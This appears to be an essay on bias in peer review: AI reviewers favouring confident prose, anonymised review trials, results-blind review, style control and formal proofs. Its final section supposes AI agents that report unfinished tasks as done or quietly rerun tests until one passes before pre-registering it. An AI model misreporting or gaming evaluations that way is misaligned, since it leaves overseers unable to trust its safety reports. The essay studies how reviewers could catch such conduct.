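Reviews were about 7 percent longer under the permissive policy. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviews, rated them 0.08 points higher in quality on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length halved this difference. Since padding alone raised quality ratings in Goldberg's experiment, the reviews may have looked better without being more useful.

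In the second comparison, the organizers randomly assigned 1,920 reviewers to a policy, and Kim's team compared reviews of the same paper written under each. Scores differed by 0.002 points across 940 papers. Reviews written under the permissive policy were again slightly longer, but this time area chairs rated the two sets of reviews about equally. In a later survey, however, 76 percent of the reviewers who had used a language model said it improved their reviews.

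Both comparisons measure the effect of the policy, which is weaker than the effect of using a model. In the survey, 22.5 percent of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model, compared with 91.5 percent under the permissive policy. If the policy changed what 69 percent of reviewers did, as these answers suggest, the second comparison is compatible with AI use raising or lowering a score by at most about 0.1 points. An AI detector found a much smaller difference, classifying 48 percent of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35 percent under the permissive policy. If the policy changed what only 13 percent of reviewers did, AI use could change a score by up to half a point.

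A model could raise the scores of confident papers and lower those of cautious ones without changing the average score, so even a precise estimate of zero wouldn't show that AI help doesn't change how sensitive reviewers are to style. To test that, the organizers would have had to vary the style of the papers too.

### Agreement with human reviewers

An AI reviewer whose scores closely match people's can still favor confident wording. Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured how close each reviewer's scores were to the average human score for the original papers, where 1 means identical. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882, compared with 0.835 for another human reviewer. But Claude also had the most one-sided preference for confident versions of any reviewer in the experiment.

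These results are compatible. The originals probably varied much less in tone than the rewritten versions, so a bias toward confidence had less chance to affect the scores. And if human reviewers have the same bias, a biased AI will agree with them more than an unbiased one. A reviewer could also do well on this measure by giving every paper a middling score, since that would never be far from the human average.

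In a smaller test, Baumann and colleagues instead measured whether reviewers gave high scores to the same papers. AI scores correlated at only 0.15 with human scores but at 0.49 with one another, so a second AI reviewer provides less independent evidence than it seems to. They also found that having a language model rewrite a paper could raise its AI scores without improving the science.

People and AI reviewers probably share a bias toward confidence. Earlier work that Macharla Vasu's team cites found that AI reviewers also respond to an author's affiliation and seniority. People and AI reviewers may differ over imperfect English, which seemed to lower academics' ratings of the science in Politzer-Ahles's experiment. But nobody has given human reviewers the 504 rewritten papers, so there is no direct evidence of which group is more biased. Bias is easier to measure in an AI reviewer, because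 it can score a second version of a paper with no memory of the first.

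## Which review procedures remove style and source cues, and do they work?

Hiding authors' names reduces the influence of reputation, although reviewers sometimes guess who wrote a paper, and it doesn't remove style cues from the writing. Reviewing a study before its results exist seems to greatly change what journals publish. Rewriting papers in a plain style might help too, but it seems nobody has tested this on reviewers. Other procedures leave the cues in place and have somebody check the work, which usually takes more effort.

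### Hiding names

In single-anonymous review, reviewers know who wrote a paper, but authors don't know who reviewed it. *Double-anonymous review*, also called double-blind, hides both identities. Authors leave their names off the manuscript and avoid phrases like "our earlier work".

Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, compared single-blind and double-blind review at a computer science conference. They randomly split the reviewers into two groups, and only one group could see authors' names and affiliations. Each of the 500 papers went to two reviewers from each group.

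Reviewers who saw names favored papers with a famous author. An author counted as famous with at least 100 publications, including three at earlier WSDM conferences. The odds of a favorable review were 1.63 times as high for these papers as for others that reviewers without names considered equally good. The odds were 1.58 times as high for papers from top universities and 2.10 times as high for papers from four big technology companies. If an ordinary paper had a 25 percent chance of a favorable review, an equally good one would have about a 35 percent chance with a famous author and 41 percent with an author from one of the companies.

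These multipliers may be too high. Reviewers who saw no names agreed only loosely (a correlation of 0.38), so their scores are a rough measure of quality. If famous authors do write better papers, the scores will miss part of the difference, and the multipliers will include that part as an effect of fame. The reviewers also requested particular papers before the organizers assigned them, so some who saw names may have received papers by authors whose work they already liked.

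The journal *Functional Ecology* ran a much larger trial. According to the British Ecological Society (2023), all authors submitted anonymous manuscripts, and the journal added a title page with the authors' details to a randomly chosen half of the 3,739 papers submitted from 2019 to 2022. It sent 1,432 of the papers to reviewers.

*Double-blind peer review affects reviewer ratings and editor decisions* (Fox et al., 2023) reports that papers reviewed without author names got lower ratings on average. Papers from more developed or more English-proficient countries did much better than the rest when reviewers could see who the authors were, but about equally well when they couldn't. Fox and colleagues describe this as a benefit that favored authors get from being identifiable, and they doubt that optional anonymity would help much, because those authors are the least likely to choose it.

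PLOS Blogs' *Unpacking the Biggest Trial Yet of Naming Authors in Peer Review* is more cautious. The researchers were editors at the journal that published the trial. The post's author could find no analysis plan written in advance, and the main analyses count "rejected, but you may resubmit" as a success. Most of the nine earlier randomized trials listed in the post found no effect, although this trial covered more manuscripts than all of them combined. In *Editors Are Biased Too*, Srivastava, Bernardino and colleagues (2024) reanalyzed the trial's data for bias among the journal's editors and argue for hiding names from editors as well.

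Removing names also doesn't make reviewers consistent. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, 530 conference submissions each went through both kinds of review, and the two lists of top-rated submissions overlapped by only 40 percent, partly because of noise. Visible names may even make reviewers look more consistent than they are, since reviewers who all defer to the same famous author will agree. Information Matters' *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* describes a study of a leading computer science conference in which hiding names reduced bias but may have increased disagreement.

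### Anonymous proposals for the Hubble telescope

Astronomers compete for time on the Hubble Space Telescope by submitting proposals to a committee. *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias* (Johnson and Kirk, 2020) describes how the organizers gradually removed names from these proposals. They first took the lead scientist's name off the front page, then replaced first names with initials, then listed the team alphabetically. Finally, in the 2018 round, they removed all information about the team and told applicants to write without revealing who they were.

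Across 15,545 applications, men's success rate was about five percentage points higher than women's before these changes and about two points higher afterward. But Johnson and Kirk's "after" period consists mostly of rounds with partial measures. Orzel reports in *Thoughts on Gender-Blind Reviews in Astronomy* that in the first fully anonymous round, the committee accepted 8.7 percent of proposals led by women and 8.0 percent of those led by men. Women led only 138 proposals in that round, 12 of which were accepted.

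The results for newcomers are more relevant to authority. Berkowitz (2021) reports in *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* that in the first three anonymous rounds, 30 percent of winning proposals came from people who had never led a successful one, compared with around 5 percent in the previous decade. There was no control group, and anonymity may have encouraged more newcomers to apply. Still, such a large increase would be surprising if reputation had made no difference before.

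Reviewers consider the team's expertise only in a later round, when they read a separate document that they can use to downgrade a proposal. An impartial observer sits in on the discussion and intervenes if reviewers start talking about the applicants instead of the science. A manager of another NASA program told Berkowitz that established researchers could otherwise "get away with things" that newcomers couldn't, such as leaving out scientific detail.

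### How often reviewers guess

In *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review*, Le Goues, Brun and colleagues (2017) asked reviewers at three software conferences to name an author if they thought they could.

| Conference | Reviews with no correct guess | Success rate when reviewers guessed | Papers with at least one correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE | 90% | 72% | 25% |
| OOPSLA | 74% | 85% | 50% |
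| PLDI | 81% | 74% | 44% |

Most reviews were effectively anonymous, but about half of the papers at two of the conferences had at least one reviewer who correctly identified an author. Self-described experts guessed more often than other reviewers, but there was little sign that they guessed more accurately. The most common clue at ASE was the paper's topic, which authors can't remove. In the *Functional Ecology* trial, 53 percent of reviewers who weren't given authors' names guessed whose work they were reading, perhaps because ecologists often become known for one species or place.

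Language models could make it easier to guess who wrote an anonymous paper. Gloire and Mitra (2026), in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, gave a model a paper's title and abstract and five possible authors. It picked the right one 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing, but did worse when the wrong candidates worked on very similar topics. Twenty graduate researchers were right only 11 percent of the time. It is odd that they did worse than chance, so I wouldn't read much into the comparison between them and the model. Still, a model could apparently give some help to a reviewer who already suspects a few people.

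Hiding authors' names creates extra administrative work, mainly in checking for conflicts of interest, because reviewers can't report that they know an author they can't identify. The PLDI chair sent reviewers lists that mixed possibly conflicted authors with random ones and asked them to mark any conflicts. None of the chairs at the three conferences found the extra work excessive, though all of them already supported double-anonymous review.

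Even perfect anonymity doesn't remove cues in the wording of a paper. *Is Blinded Review Enough?* examined proposals that reviewers had scored without seeing names. Men and women tended to use broad and narrow words differently, which helped explain why women got lower scores. But the features of the text that predicted higher scores did not predict better innovative performance later, so word choice was apparently a cue with little validity. However, the study didn't hold content fixed, and a broad word can reflect a broader idea.

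### Hiding results

Reviewers may also judge a study by how exciting or tidy its results look. *Results-blind review* prevents this by having them judge the question and method first. In its best-known form, the Registered Report, authors submit their hypotheses, methods and planned analyses before collecting any data. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. After the study, the reviewers check whether the authors followed the plan and whether their conclusions fit the data.

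Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 Registered Reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96 percent of the ordinary papers and 44 percent of the Registered Reports.

Some of the difference may come from what researchers choose to study. More than half of the Registered Reports were replications, which researchers often run because they doubt the original finding. But even among those on new questions, only about half of the hypotheses were supported. Researchers may also choose this format for riskier hypotheses. Even so, psychologists would have to be extraordinarily good at predicting results for 96 percent of all the hypotheses they test to be supported.

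Registered Reports don't hide authors' names or make the writing plain, so a well-written plan may still have an advantage. They also delay the start of a study and don't suit exploratory research, where researchers don't yet know what they are looking for. Their main strength is that reviewers see the plan before the study begins, when they can still get a bad test changed and there is no impressive result to make it seem better than it is.

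### Removing style

The simplest way to reduce differences in style is a fixed template, such as an abstract with separate headings for the method and the results. A template makes missing information easier to spot, but authors can still fill it with confident prose.

A stricter option is to have authors list each claim with its evidence and what it assumes. For the invented safety report, the list might look like this:

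| Claim | Evidence | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The trained model lied in 2% of the test scenarios | Logs of 2,000 scenarios | The scoring was correct |
| It would lie in at most 4.7% of all scenarios from this source | The first claim and the theorem | The scenarios came independently from one source |
| It deceives users in fewer than 5% of real interactions | The second claim | Real interactions resemble the template |

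The third row shows a flaw that was hidden in forty pages of good prose. But an author who hasn't noticed the assumption, or doesn't want to mention it, will leave it out. So the reviewer should fill in the last column, or at least try to before seeing the author's version.

The most thorough option is to rewrite every submission in one plain style before reviewers see it. The consultant's paragraph about speed cameras might become: "Ten junctions had the most crashes last year. The council put cameras there. The junctions had fewer crashes this year. The author concludes that the cameras worked." This version makes it easier to notice that regression to the mean could explain the drop.

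I know of no experiment that gave reviewers the same research with and without one of these three procedures and counted the errors they found. Rewriting every paper by hand would take far too long. A language model could do it quickly, but it might change the content.

Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, found that language models sometimes added new technical points to human-written peer reviews, even when asked only to improve grammar and clarity. This was more likely when the request included the paper under review, didn't tell the model to preserve the content, or set a word limit longer than the draft. Models tended to write up to the limit. In one example, the excerpt from the original review lists strengths, questions and a suggestion, while the excerpt from the polished version also recommends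 rejecting the paper.

These were reviews, which are much shorter than papers, but a model that rewrites a paper could make the same mistake. It could also make claims sound more certain, as other models did with scientific findings. Improving the argument might be just as harmful, because if the model fills a gap or quietly resolves a contradiction, reviewers will approve reasoning that isn't in the paper.

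Someone has to compare the rewrite with the original, claim by claim. The authors are the obvious choice, but they may not object to changes that help them. A second model could look for additions. When Saha and colleagues used one this way, its answers matched human consensus on 88 percent of 50 pairs, which makes it useful for a first pass but too unreliable to be the only check. Reviewers should also be able to see the original after recording their scores.

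Some organizers instead try to screen out AI-written text. Saha and colleagues note that one track of the 2026 NeurIPS conference rejected 178 submissions (18.4 percent) for substantial AI use. Such screening makes style a reason for rejection rather than removing it as a cue, and detectors make mistakes. Two commercial detectors labeled just over 3 percent of human-written, AI-polished reviews as AI-generated. At a conference with 75,000 reviews, a 3 percent error rate could produce 2,250 false accusations. The estimate that AI generated 21 percent of ICLR 2026 reviews probably includes some that people wrote and AI only polished.

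### Adjusting for style

*Style control* leaves the text alone and estimates how much of people's preference for it comes from length and formatting. It is mostly a method for comparing language models. People see answers from two models, A and B, and vote for the better one. A regression then assumes that

ln(P(A beats B) / P(B beats A)) = (q_A − q_B) + w × (s_A − s_B)

where q is a model's quality, s measures the length and formatting of its answer, and w is the weight that voters seem to give to style. The left side is the *log-odds* that A wins, which is 0 when A and B are equally likely to win. In practice, length, headings, lists and bold type each get their own weight. Because each model appears in many votes, with answers of different lengths, the regression can estimate both its quality and the weights.

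Suppose A wins 60 percent of the time. Its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. If the regression attributes 0.25 of this, more than half, to A's longer answers, the remaining 0.155 corresponds to a win rate of about 54 percent.

But the weight on length may include real quality. A model usually writes more when it can answer a question fully, and voters may prefer the fuller answer because it is better. The regression gives each model a single quality score, so when a longer answer is unusually good for that model, the regression attributes the vote to length. Suppose that 0.15 of the 0.25 in the example came from useful content. Subtracting only the other 0.10 would give A a win rate of about 58 percent, so the adjustment to 54 percent penalized A for useful content. Conversely, if the regression omits a cue such as an assertive tone, it will count the votes won by that tone as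 quality.

Style control is hard to apply to papers because each paper normally has only one version. If a long paper gets a high score, organizers can't tell from the score whether the reviewer liked the length or the research. They could estimate the average effect of length with an experiment like Goldberg's, which kept the content of peer reviews fixed and found that padding raised their scores by about half a point. But subtracting an average effect from every long paper's score would be unfair to papers that needed the space, and could lead authors to leave out details.

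### Checking the work

A reviewer who has checked a claim has less need to judge it by how the paper looks. The easiest check is often to rerun the authors' code on their data. This can catch calculation errors and made-up numbers, but not a badly designed test like the one in the invented safety report.

Replication goes further, because other people collect new data. In 2015, a large group of psychologists called the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 peer-reviewed studies. Ninety-seven percent of the original studies had reported statistically significant results, but only 36 percent of the replications did. Replication is expensive, though, and if the new team copies a flawed method, it may get the same wrong answer.

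Organizers can also test how well reviewers spot weaknesses by adding some to a paper. In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight to a paper that the *BMJ* had accepted, then sent it out for review. The 221 reviewers who responded noticed an average of two, and 16 percent noticed none. Hiding the authors' names made no difference to how many they found, though it can make reviewers fairer to unknown authors.

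Planted errors also give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers catch 6 of 20 planted errors, or 30 percent, and also find 3 real ones. If they are equally good at spotting both kinds, there were probably around 10 real errors, and about 7 remain. Software engineers use the same method to estimate how many bugs testing has missed.

With only 20 planted errors, the estimate is very imprecise. The true detection rate could easily be anywhere from 12 to 54 percent, which would mean 6 to 25 real errors. The estimate also depends on the planted errors being as hard to find as the real ones. People tend to plant the kinds of mistakes they can think of, which may leave out the most dangerous ones. Organizers must also remove the planted errors before anyone relies on the papers.

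Computer-checked proofs offer much more certainty, but about a narrower question. A small program checks every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, so the author's name and writing style have no effect on the result. Readers can skip the proof, but they still need to read the formal statement and its definitions, because the program can't check whether these match what the author meant to prove. If a theorem begins "for every model that lies in fewer than 0 percent of conversations", Lean will accept a proof of any conclusion, because no such model exists.

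The program also does not check the prose around the theorem. It could confirm the bound in the invented safety report, but not the summary's claim about deployed interactions. Formalizing the theorem would still help, because the formal statement would have to include the assumption that all the scenarios come independently from one source. A reviewer could then ask whether real conversations come from that source too.

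### Reviewing safety research by AI agents

Hiding the author is harder and less clearly desirable when an AI agent has written a safety report. A report on an unreleased model practically identifies the company that built it, and reviewers may need to know which agent did the work. If that agent tends to report unfinished tasks as done, reviewers should look for missing steps. If it comes from the same family as the model it is assessing, the two may have the same blind spots. An AI reviewer from that family may share them too, in addition to favoring a confident tone.

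One solution is to reveal the source only after an initial review. *The Role of Author Identities in Peer Review* (Shah, 2023) describes a theoretical computer science conference that hid authors' names until each reviewer had submitted an initial review, then revealed them and let the reviewer change the review. For safety reports, reviewers could first judge the argument without knowing, as far as possible, whether a person or an agent wrote it. If an agent wrote it, they would then learn which one, what instructions it had and what it tried that failed. The organizers could record any change in the assessment and ask for a reason.

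Reviewers on the Hubble committee can mark a proposal down after reading about the team's expertise. A similar approach would work here. An agent's poor record could be a reason to check its report more closely, but reports from agents with good records would still get the usual checks.

Results-blind review probably suits this research best, because the flaw in a report like the invented one is in the choice of test. Reviewers would approve the test before the agent ran it, and someone else would write the scenarios and keep them from the agent. But Registered Reports depend on the authors not having seen the results, and an agent might run a hundred versions of a test overnight and then submit a plan for the one that worked. Reviewers would therefore need complete logs that the agent doesn't control.

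Plain-style rewriting is worth testing here. Style control is less useful because it corrects averages over many comparisons, while a developer has to decide about one model. Until plain-style rewriting has been tested, a reviewer with only an hour could ask the developer to rerun the code and use the hour to write down what must be true for each claim to hold.
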